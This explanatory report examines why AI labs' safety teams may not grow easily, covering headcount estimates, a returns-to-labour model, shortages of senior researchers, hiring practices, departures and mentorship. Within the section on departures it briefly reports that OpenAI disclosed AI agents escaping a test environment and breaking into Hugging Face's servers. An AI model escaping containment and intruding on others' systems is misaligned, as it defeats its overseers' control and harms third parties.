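# Limits on growing AI lab safety teams: talent, mentorship and coordination

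## What are lab safety teams, and what would falling returns look like?

A lab safety team is a group of employees at an AI developer, or "lab", whose main job is to make the company's models safe. Four of the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all have such staff, though in very different numbers. Critics of these companies often say the teams are too small. Others answer that enlarging them would soon add little safety, because the work does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. Economists would call this a claim about falling returns. The claim has several versions, which are easy to confuse.

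The teams do roughly four kinds of work. Alignment researchers look for ways to train a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, including on tasks where they cannot easily check the result. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a model represent. Evaluators test what a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into computer systems. Safeguards staff build protections into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for misuse.

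In 2024, Google DeepMind described how it divided safety work among its teams. One team, AGI Safety & Alignment, handled extreme risks (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do). Part of that team did alignment research and interpretability. This group worked heavily on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into pieces a person can try to name, and released a full set of them for two of Google's open models. The other part, Frontier Safety, wrote the company's framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and tested successive Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. A separate team, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Another team worked on aligning models with people who hold differing values.

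This division of labour affects any attempt to measure returns, because the teams produce different kinds of output. Moving a known technique into a production model is mostly operational work, which Google DeepMind seldom publishes. A new member of the research team may write three papers in a year, while a new member of Gemini Safety may write none but change how the product behaves for every user.

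### How many people do this work

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published a tally of AI labs' safety staff in March 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She called it a "rough estimate" and said that investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, and notes that Olson's counting method is undisclosed. Because the figures are second-hand and the original estimate was rough, they show little more than the order of magnitude, which is hundreds of people across the four companies.

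Google DeepMind's figures are older but come from inside the company. Its AGI Safety & Alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. A team member put its size in 2024 at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries, so it must have started 2023 with about 16 to 26.

A 2025 count of the whole field found about 620 full-time equivalents doing technical safety research at 68 active organisations, and about 490 more working on policy, governance and advocacy at 45 organisations. In 2022, the same person had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other group. An exponential curve fitted to the technical headcount since 2010 rises by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years.

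The 2025 count and Olson's are hard to reconcile. The 2025 list gives OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30. About half a year later, Mentat put OpenAI alone at roughly 200. OpenAI's safety staff almost certainly did not grow thirteenfold in that time. The 2025 list was meant to cover research on the risks of very advanced AI, and the figure of 200 presumably includes many people whom that list leaves out. The list's maker also estimated staff numbers from organisations' websites and listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Other researchers objected that the list misses people who work on safety at universities or at companies that do not use the label.

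### Who counts as safety staff

Anthropic has many borderline cases. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was hiring analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm to stop its AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Almost everyone would call that safety work, though none of it is alignment research. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that measures how the company's model, Claude, affects how people think, work and relate to one another, and uses the findings to change the model. A broad count of safety staff would include both groups, but a count limited to people trying to keep future systems under control would exclude them.

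Changing who counts as a member of a safety team can make the team appear to grow when it hasn't. Google DeepMind's range of 30 to 50 people describes one team at one time. Comparing the low figure from one report with the high figure from the next would suggest 67% growth even if the team had hired nobody. That is more than the team actually grew in either period.

It is hard to draw a clear line between safety and capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) sought a definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use to restrict the computing power labs spend on making AI more capable. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort activities by their true effect on progress, so they deliberately chose a definition that may label harmless work "capabilities" but is less likely to miss real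 capabilities work. They also designed it to hold up even if companies reframe what they do to avoid the label. Safety headcounts raise the same worry, because a lab that wants to look careful has a reason to use the word "safety" broadly, and a critic has a reason to use it narrowly.

A safety team's share of staff also depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees. Many of the newer jobs are commercial. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles rose over a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a lab grew from 2,000 employees to 5,000 while its safety team grew from 100 to 200, the team would have doubled but its share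 would have fallen from 5% to 4%. A falling share reflects the company's priorities, or perhaps only the growth of its sales force. It doesn't show whether the safety team shrank, much less what an extra researcher would have added.

Labs' safety work can also be measured by the share of compute (processing capacity) it uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure measures compute at one company over one week, so it can't be compared directly with a staff share averaged over four companies.

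A third approach counts publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, and then estimated how safety's share changed over time. That share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic result surprised the author, but it is shaky because the count missed many posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Some of the decline may therefore reflect where the company posts. A more basic problem is that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications does not measure its share of all research.

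### Marginal product and the returns exponent

Even with a perfect headcount, the size of a team would not settle whether it should be bigger. For that one needs its marginal product: the extra useful output gained from one more person, with everything else held fixed. A simple formula makes this easier to reason about:

output = a × L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers, and a stands for everything else that affects output, such as tools and compute. λ (lambda) is the returns exponent. Doubling the team multiplies output by 2^λ. If λ is 1, output doubles. If λ is 0.7, output rises by about 62%, and if λ is 0.4, it rises by about 32%.

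| Returns exponent λ | Extra output from doubling the team | Output of a team ten times as large | Team growth needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 62% | 5.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 32% | 2.5 times | 5.7 times |

The last column should worry a manager, because at λ = 0.4 a lab needs about 280 people to double the output of a team of 50.

The formula's slope, which is the marginal product, is λ × a × L^(λ−1). This equals λ times the average output per person, so an estimate of λ is also an estimate of how the next hire compares with the typical colleague. If a team of 50 produces 20 units of useful output in a year, the average is 0.4 units each. The fifty-first person then adds 0.4 units if λ is 1, about 0.28 if λ is 0.7 and about 0.16 if λ is 0.4.

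The economist Charles Jones used this exponent, λ, in a 1995 model of economic growth. Earlier models had assumed that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of discoveries. Jones allowed for duplication. When many people search at the same time, some of them find the same thing, and the second discovery adds nothing. His model had a separate term for the effect of past discoveries, which can make the next one easier or harder. If good safety problems are running out, that effect belongs in the separate term, and λ could still be 1.

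For a single team, λ reflects more than duplicated work. Later hires may be less able than earlier ones, or everyone may spend more of the week in meetings as the team grows. Either would make the measured λ less than 1 even if no two people ever did the same experiment.

A shortage of other inputs also lowers the returns from adding people. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute raises it by 100%. A lab that doubled its safety team without giving it more compute might therefore see disappointing results that had nothing to do with the people. The model describes progress in building AI, and safety research may depend on compute more or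 less than that. Theoretical work needs hardly any. Still, a lab that is serious about expansion would not hold everything else fixed.

### Three claims that people run together

"Safety teams have diminishing returns" can mean that each hire adds less than the one before, which is true in the formula for any λ below 1. This is the mildest version of the claim and the easiest to believe, and it is not by itself a reason to avoid hiring. If a team grows from 50 people producing 0.4 units each to 100 people producing 0.3 each, output per person falls by a quarter, but total output rises from 20 units to 30.

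Falling returns can also mean that a hire adds less than they cost, and labour at the leading labs is very expensive. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's spending on staff at more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That is an average over the whole company, and safety researchers may cost more or less. If a safety hire costs $1.2 million a year and adds λ times as much as the team's average member, a hire at λ = 0.7 pays for themselves if the average member produces at least $1.7 million worth of safety a year. At λ = 0.4, the average member would have to produce at least $3 million worth.

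The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide what the "worth of safety" is. A company may value a safeguard by the lawsuits and bad press it prevents. A member of the public who thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people would put an enormous value on even a small cut in that risk, so a hire could be worth making at almost any λ above zero. Two people can therefore agree completely about how research teams work and still disagree about whether to expand one. The wage bill also leaves out the compute a new researcher uses, the time they take from colleagues, and the valuable work they might have done elsewhere.

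In the most extreme case of falling returns, a new hire reduces total output. The formula can't represent this, because with any positive λ each extra person raises output. A hire's marginal product is negative only if they reduce their colleagues' output by more than they add themselves. For example, ten researchers might each produce one unit a month. An eleventh joins and produces half a unit, but takes up a tenth of everyone else's time with questions and reviews. The original ten now produce nine units between them, so the team's total falls from ten units to nine and a half.

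Evidence that each new hire adds less is often mistaken for evidence that new hires reduce a team's total output. A finding that output per person falls in larger groups supports the first claim, but every hire could still have increased total output. Judging whether the hires were worth their cost would also require an estimate of the output's value.

### Speed limits and size limits

In a year, the newcomer in the last example may produce a full unit and take up very little of anyone's time. A hire can therefore lower output this quarter and raise it for years afterwards, so the short-term loss is a reason only to avoid hiring too many people at once.

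If the speed of growth is limited, a team can add only so many people a year before the quality of its work suffers. If final size is limited, more people add little beyond some point, however slowly they join. A team that can absorb 30% growth a year and has no size limit can go from 50 people to 100 in under three years and to 500 in about nine. If its size limit is 100, the extra six years of growth would add little. Google DeepMind's growth of 39% and then 37% shows that one team could hire at that pace, but not whether it became more or less productive per person.

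If the limit is on how fast a safety team can grow, a lab should start hiring and training before it urgently needs the people, because spending more later cannot make up for a late start. If the limit is on the team's size, further money does more good elsewhere, perhaps in compute or in research groups outside the company. The distinction is less clear when there is a deadline. For someone who expects dangerous systems within two years, a team that will be excellent in six comes too late, so a limit on speed has the same effect as a limit on size.

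Four limits come up most often in arguments about safety teams. Researchers experienced enough to set a direction and work without supervision are scarce, so a lab that hires fast must take less experienced people or leave jobs unfilled. Each experienced researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the guidance gets worse. As a team grows, its members spend more of their time coordinating their work. And good research problems may run out, or at least those that a new person could start on right away.

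The shortage of experienced people and mentors seems to limit how fast teams can grow, since well-trained newcomers can fill both roles a few years later. Coordination and the supply of problems seem more likely to limit how large teams can get. There are exceptions to both. Managers can reorganise a team so that its parts need to talk less, new models bring new problems, and some research skill may depend on talent that training cannot supply.

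### What counts as output

A safety team's "output" could mean the papers it writes, the safeguards it gets into products or the amount by which it reduces risk. These can change independently, so the discussion above simplifies by treating output as a single, countable quantity.

Papers are the easiest output to count but probably the worst measure of what a safety team contributes. Even an excellent paper may change nothing in any model. A larger team can also split the same findings across more papers, which raises the count without adding knowledge. The count also leaves out nearly all the operational work of teams such as Gemini Safety.

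Shipped safeguards are closer to what the public wants from these teams, but they vary greatly in importance. One filter that reliably blocks help with a biological weapon may matter more than twenty minor adjustments. Much of the work is also defensive. As models become more capable and attackers find new methods, a team can work at full capacity just to keep the failure rate steady, and would seem to have produced nothing if judged by that rate alone.

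Reduced risk is the outcome that matters, and it is the hardest to observe. The worst outcomes that safety teams worry about have not happened, so nobody can compare their frequency before and after an expansion, and outsiders have to rely on judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety report. The reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Such grades can show which company takes more visible precautions, but not how much risk the fiftieth or hundredth researcher removed.

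Data are scarce even for less dramatic harms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track progress over time on fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. It also cites research in which improving one dimension, such as safety, worsened another, such as accuracy. A team might therefore improve the number it reports while making the model worse in a way that nobody measured. Some critics go much further and argue that nothing the labs' safety teams currently do could prevent a catastrophe. On that view, the marginal product of additional staff is about zero at any team size, for reasons unrelated to hiring.

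The estimate of λ depends on how output and staff are measured. Suppose a team doubles over two years while its papers go from 20 a year to 30 and its shipped safeguards from four to five. λ is then about 0.58 measured by papers and about 0.32 measured by safeguards. If a stricter definition of safety staff shows the team growing from 30 people to 50 instead of doubling, the estimate based on papers rises to about 0.79. The models, the compute and the researchers' AI tools would also have changed over those two years, so none of these figures would isolate the effect of extra people. Arguments about returns to safety staff therefore have to rely heavily on evidence from software projects, training programmes and other sciences, where people and results are somewhat easier to count.

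## Are experienced safety researchers the scarce ingredient?

The most common explanation for why labs can't easily grow their safety teams is a shortage of senior researchers, who can set a research direction, work independently and guide others. Many more people have studied machine learning and want to help. Most public evidence about the shortage comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors.

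### What hiring managers wanted in 2024 and 2025

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They wanted to check a common claim that a lack of research leadership holds AI safety back, and found it only partly right. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders had run out of time, and even there, people skills often mattered more than deep insight.

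The interviewers sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but they contribute most by managing people and projects. Few people fit one type exactly, and the differences fade with experience.

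Safety teams at the big labs wanted iterators most and amplifiers second. The labs had a large backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and hoped that experienced iterators would clear it. They also required very strong programming skills, since many developers would struggle in a codebase as large as a lab's. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most and iterators second, because they began to need help with management at around 20 people. Few organisations were looking for connectors, though most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record.

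In 2024, the labs were shorter of skilled people to carry out research than of people to set its direction. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. In a comment on the study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that their team considered management its most important opening. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without them.

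By the last quarter of 2025 the emphasis had shifted. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described how the shortage of senior people affects hiring. They said each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation with no guidance to spare has to hire people who need almost none. It also has to avoid weak hires, because they use up scarce supervision. Managers therefore rely on references from people they trust who have worked with the candidate, and give these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

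Managers trust a recommendation from someone they know more than any other signal, and this could make the shortage of good people look worse than it is. They may overlook capable researchers who have never worked with anyone known in the field.

The interviewees also expected AI agents to take over much of the routine experimental work. Labs still wanted iterators at the end of 2025, but most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. If they are right, connectors will soon be in short supply. Few organisations wanted them in 2024, and they take the longest to develop.

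Both studies blend the answers into a consensus, so readers can't tell how many lab managers held a given view. In the second, which is presented as a synthesis of impressions, one person conducted and analysed all the interviews. One commenter on the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need with asking a company how many CEOs it wants. More importantly for the question of returns, a manager's request for 50 iterators doesn't show what the fiftieth would add.

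### Is there independent support?

In January 2026 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a list of jobs that safety organisations find hard to fill. The first is research management, which requires some familiarity with the research and real skill with people, but most applicants who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. The list also includes executives who have run teams of 30 or more, founders, mid-career professionals and support staff. It draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who also worked on both interview studies, so it is not an independent check on those studies. However, 80,000 Hours says that other leaders had told it similar things.

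A spring 2026 review of the field's talent constraints covers roughly three years of published material. The reviewer concluded, as MATS did, that technical research has many young researchers arriving but too few senior ones to guide them. The reviewer estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from safety fellowships in 2026, though many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In the 2025 headcount, only about 620 people were doing technical safety research full-time. The reviewer also warned that much of the material came from a few sources, especially MATS and Kidd.

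In December 2025 the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which jobs were hardest to fill. Shah said the team had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it". These jobs involved more software engineering and less machine learning research than two years earlier, though he still valued research taste, the ability to pick questions that turn out to be worth the effort. The hire Google DeepMind struggles to find may therefore be an experienced engineer who has never written a safety paper. According to MATS Research, labs tend to fill such jobs from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. A lab willing to take engineers off other projects could expand this part of its safety work without finding any new alignment researchers.

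### Hundreds of applicants, yet empty posts

Interviews from 2026 describe AI safety jobs staying open for months despite many promising applicants, which is not what one would expect if good people were scarce. The researchers, who were studying how people enter the field, spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people who lead or recruit for safety organisations. The professionals had about 15 years of experience on average, in fields such as technology, law and government. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance.

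Some hiring processes were slow. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

A large number of applications doesn't necessarily mean many strong candidates, however. AI tools make applications easy to write, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. At one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A reviewer who spends between 30 seconds and five minutes on each of 670 applications will have trouble telling whether they include 20 excellent people or two.

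The sample is also skewed. Most of the career changers came forward after reading the team's earlier article about hiring problems, and people who had moved into the field easily had less reason to respond. Many of the jobs the career changers discussed were in operations, management or policy. Their stories are good evidence that hiring in the field can be slow and confusing, but weaker evidence about the supply of senior alignment researchers available to labs.

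### Four explanations and what each predicts

Safety jobs could stay open for a long time despite many applicants for at least four reasons. People with the necessary skills may be scarce. Employers may be too cautious or may test for the wrong things. The company may cap the number of posts, regardless of how many people the safety team wants to hire. Or the best candidates may take better-paid work on making models more capable.

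| Explanation | Pay | Length of vacancies | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scarcity | Rises for senior people much more than for juniors | Long for senior posts, short for junior ones | Would mostly do poorly in the job |
| Cautious or poor hiring | Need not rise | Long even when good people apply | Many would do well |
| Headcount caps | Need not rise | Few posts advertised, and those fill quickly | Include people the team wanted to hire |
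| Competition from capabilities work | Higher for capabilities work needing the same skills | Shorter when safety pay rises | Mostly weak, since the best took other jobs |

Nobody can test the predictions about pay with the public figures. The estimate that Anthropic spends over $100,000 per employee per month covers its sales staff as well as its researchers. Even a steep rise in senior safety pay would fit both true scarcity and competition from capabilities teams. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the same person could earn in safety and in capabilities work, and how often candidates turn down safety jobs for capabilities jobs. Competition is plausible. Shah told Wiblin that alignment research on near-term problems looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research", so people who can do one can probably do the other. But this similarity doesn't show how many people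 safety teams lose to capabilities work.

Evidence on how long posts stay vacant is anecdotal, but it suggests that employers are cautious. Some career changers had met employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. That can be sensible. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of output a month, while a bad one reduces the team's output by a net unit a month for six months and then leaves the post empty. A quick process picks a good person 60% of the time, and one that takes eight months does so 80% of the time. Over two years, the two processes yield almost the same output on average, 12 units for the quick one and 11.6 for the slow one. If a bad hire reduces output by three units a month, the slow process yields more, at 9.2 units against 7.2. If the reduction is one unit a month but only the first year matters, the quick process yields more, at 4.8 units against 2.4.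 Caution therefore makes most sense for a team that has plenty of time and whose senior staff would lose a lot of time to a bad hire. Many people in AI safety believe they have little time, which makes eight-month hiring processes hard to defend.

This example also shows why scarcity and caution are hard to separate. According to MATS Research's interviews, employers are picky because supervision is scarce. If so, having more senior staff would make each hiring mistake less harmful, and employers would fill vacancies sooner even without redesigning the hiring process.

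The most revealing test would be the quality of rejected candidates, which the interviewers in these studies did not measure. A lab could look up what the candidates it narrowly rejected went on to do, or hire a few of them at random and compare them with its other hires a year later. For now there are only scattered cases. In an earlier round of interviews by the team that studied career changers, one organisation described hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience for a job dealing with outside institutions. It said the person learned enough about the field within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Inexperience seems to be a bigger problem in research jobs. Yams and colleagues thought that iterators from other fields can need six months or more of extra training, and that hiring connectors from outside is nearly impossible.

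According to the spring 2026 review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though the most popular ones receive thousands of applications. Either too few applicants are good enough, or the programmes have set the bar too high. It is unclear which, because nobody knows how the people just below the bar would have done.

Headcount caps have the most direct support. Some larger, established organisations, which the study doesn't name, told MATS Research that internal rules on allocating posts had stopped them from growing when they clearly had the capacity. In his summary of the Shah interview, Wiblin notes that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI but doesn't explain why, so it may or may not be an example. Where a cap limits hiring, the company's management has chosen the team's size. A small team is then not evidence that another researcher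 would add little, since the people who run it may have been asking for one.

The shortage of researchers who can work independently is probably real, because managers at quite different organisations describe it. Hiring practices seem to make it worse. In operations and management, where outsiders can sometimes learn what they need in weeks, poor hiring seems to explain more of the shortage.

### Why the next hire may be weaker than the average one

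Scarcity lowers the returns to hiring even if team members spend no time coordinating. If an employer hires the strongest applicants first, the twentieth hire will be weaker than the first. As the team grows from the same pool, each new hire is below the team's average and lowers it.

Three things weaken this effect. First, the pool of applicants can grow. If 2% of applicants meet the bar, 1,000 applicants yield 20 suitable people and 2,000 yield 40, so a team can hire twice as many without lowering its standard. This holds only if the new applicants are as likely to meet the bar as the old ones, and they may not be, because AI has made applications easier to write. Even if the number of suitable applicants does grow, this helps fill junior posts first, because most of the 2026 fellows will need years of practice before they can lead research.

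Second, employers are not very good at ranking candidates. According to the spring 2026 review, scores from even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance. If that correlation is 0.5, a candidate who scores one standard deviation lower is on average only half a standard deviation worse at the job. The twentieth person on the list is therefore closer to the first than their scores imply. Imprecise selection is bad for the employer, but it means that quality falls more slowly as the team grows.

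Finally, a hire's value depends on who is already on the team. In the discussion of the 2024 study, one of its authors guessed that five iterators, an amplifier and a connector would achieve more than 30 iterators. The same author estimated that a manager who makes room for five to ten more hires is worth 2.5 to five ordinary employees. A team short of managers could therefore gain more from hiring one than it gains from its average member.

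The returns exponent, λ, applies to a fixed pool of candidates. A team that grows over five years while its field also grows might maintain its hiring standards with no fall in output per person. That would not show that the lab could have doubled the team in six months with the same result.

### Senior people who leave

The supply of experienced researchers also depends on how many stay. A team of 50 that loses a tenth of its members each year needs five hires to stay the same size and 20 to grow by 30%. Losing senior people does more harm than the drop in headcount, because they also guide others. If ten of the 50 are senior and each guides four colleagues, the departure of two leaves eight colleagues without guidance.

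OpenAI has had the most public departures. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher there, resigned in 2024 after a long disagreement with the company's leaders over its priorities. He complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Later that year Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (Fortune, 2024). He suspected that colleagues who had resigned shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and was not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported further resignations by safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

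Some apparent losses of safety researchers are transfers. In 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its aim that AGI should benefit everyone. It later disbanded the team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran the company's work on catastrophic risks, gave up that job to become an intern at OpenAI and write code again, the newsletter Obsolete reported. The company kept all eight people, but it may have lost much of their safety work. A senior researcher who resigns from a lab to do safety research elsewhere is a loss to the lab but not to the field.

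David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but that this was no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but objected to the pace the company set for them, which more hiring would not necessarily change.

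That same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, and the two sides still disagree about the reasons. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two of the three, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

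In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its rules on sensitive information. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations on safety and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

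The former employees give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. Balesni said he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment to NPR, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

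Three people are only about 1.5% of a safety staff of 200. Any larger loss would come from experienced researchers who leave or decline to join because they believe the three. That would hurt OpenAI more than the field, since a researcher who avoids one lab can still work at another.

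## How many newcomers can one experienced researcher train?

A lab can replace the senior researchers it loses by hiring from other safety teams or by training its own. Hiring from other teams doesn't change the total number of senior researchers in the field, so that number depends mostly on how many newcomers the current ones can train and how long the training takes.

### What a newcomer learns from a mentor

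Newcomers to safety research can learn a lot on their own. Papers and courses are easy to find, and someone who writes a faulty program usually finds out within minutes or hours. Research taste takes much longer to learn. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised dozens of junior researchers, attributed this to slow feedback. His definition of taste includes decisions within a project, such as which direction to follow and which experiment would settle a question. A researcher may learn within days or weeks whether an experiment was well designed, but it takes months to learn whether the whole project was a good idea.

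If a project takes four months, a newcomer working alone gets only three results a year from which to judge their choice of projects. These are hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or bad code. A mentor who has seen many projects can comment on ten proposals in an afternoon. The mentor will sometimes be wrong, but the newcomer hears the reasoning and can compare it with their own.

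Reading papers is a poor substitute for working with a mentor, because researchers mostly publish the projects that worked and seldom describe the ideas they dropped. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that people in the field's shared offices in Berkeley and London pick up things nobody publishes, partly because researchers can't always give their honest views in public. Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers, worried during the COVID-19 pandemic that remote work would hurt mentees. Kellogg Insight explains that meeting face to face is the best way for mentors to pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

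Research taste takes years to acquire, but a mentor can use it to point out a dead end or suggest a cleaner experiment in an hour a week, leaving the rest of the work to the junior researcher. This makes the junior more productive straight away, but it doesn't necessarily make them a senior researcher. If the mentor makes every important choice, a junior could finish three good papers with almost no practice at making those choices. A lab could therefore get good work from many juniors and still train few people to lead.

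### A simple model of growth

Suppose each senior researcher trains k juniors over T years. A share p of those juniors become seniors and stay, and a fraction d of the existing seniors leave each year. Over T years, the number of seniors grows by a factor of:

(1 − d)^T + pk

The first term is the share of the original seniors who remain, and the second is the number of new seniors for each original one. Suppose a team starts with ten seniors, and k = 3, T = 3, p = 0.5 and d = 0.1. After three years, about seven of the original seniors remain. The ten have trained 30 juniors, 15 of whom have become seniors. The team now has about 22 seniors, which is growth of 31% a year.

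The values in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

| Juniors per senior (k) | Years of training (T) | Share who become seniors and stay (p) | Seniors leaving each year (d) | Growth in seniors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 4% |

Lengthening the training from three years to five roughly halves the growth rate. Departures slow growth most when k is low. If the share of seniors leaving each year doubles, annual growth falls from 10% to 4% in the team with k = 2, while the team with k = 3 still grows by 26% a year.

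In the model, mentorship limits how fast a team can grow but not how large it can get, because every new senior can train more juniors. At 31% annual growth, ten seniors become 100 in just under nine years; at 10%, it takes about 24 years. But a team shrinks if it trains too few people to replace those who leave. With k = 1 and p = 0.25, the number of seniors falls slightly every three years, however much the lab spends on junior salaries.

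Google DeepMind's safety team grew by 39% in 2023. If a tenth of seniors leave each year and training takes three years, the team could sustain that rate from its own trainees only if each senior trained about two new seniors every three years. The team may instead have hired people trained elsewhere, or taken on more juniors per senior for a while. At 21% a year, the long-run growth rate of the field's technical headcount, each senior would have to train only about one new senior every three years.

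The model also assumes that new seniors teach as well as the people who taught them. If hurried promotions lowered p from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second three-year period and 0.32 in the third, ten seniors would become about 73 after nine years instead of 111.

### How many juniors mentors take on

Nanda takes on about eight MATS scholars every six months or so. He pairs them up, gives each pair a project and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That takes six hours a week, which he said he could fit into about one evening. But he finds it hard to make people move on, so at the time of the interview he had about 16 scholars, which he called "kind of an issue". On the same schedule, 16 scholars would take 12 hours a week, on top of his job leading a team of about eight. He has worked with about 60 scholars, according to his profile on the programme's website, MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

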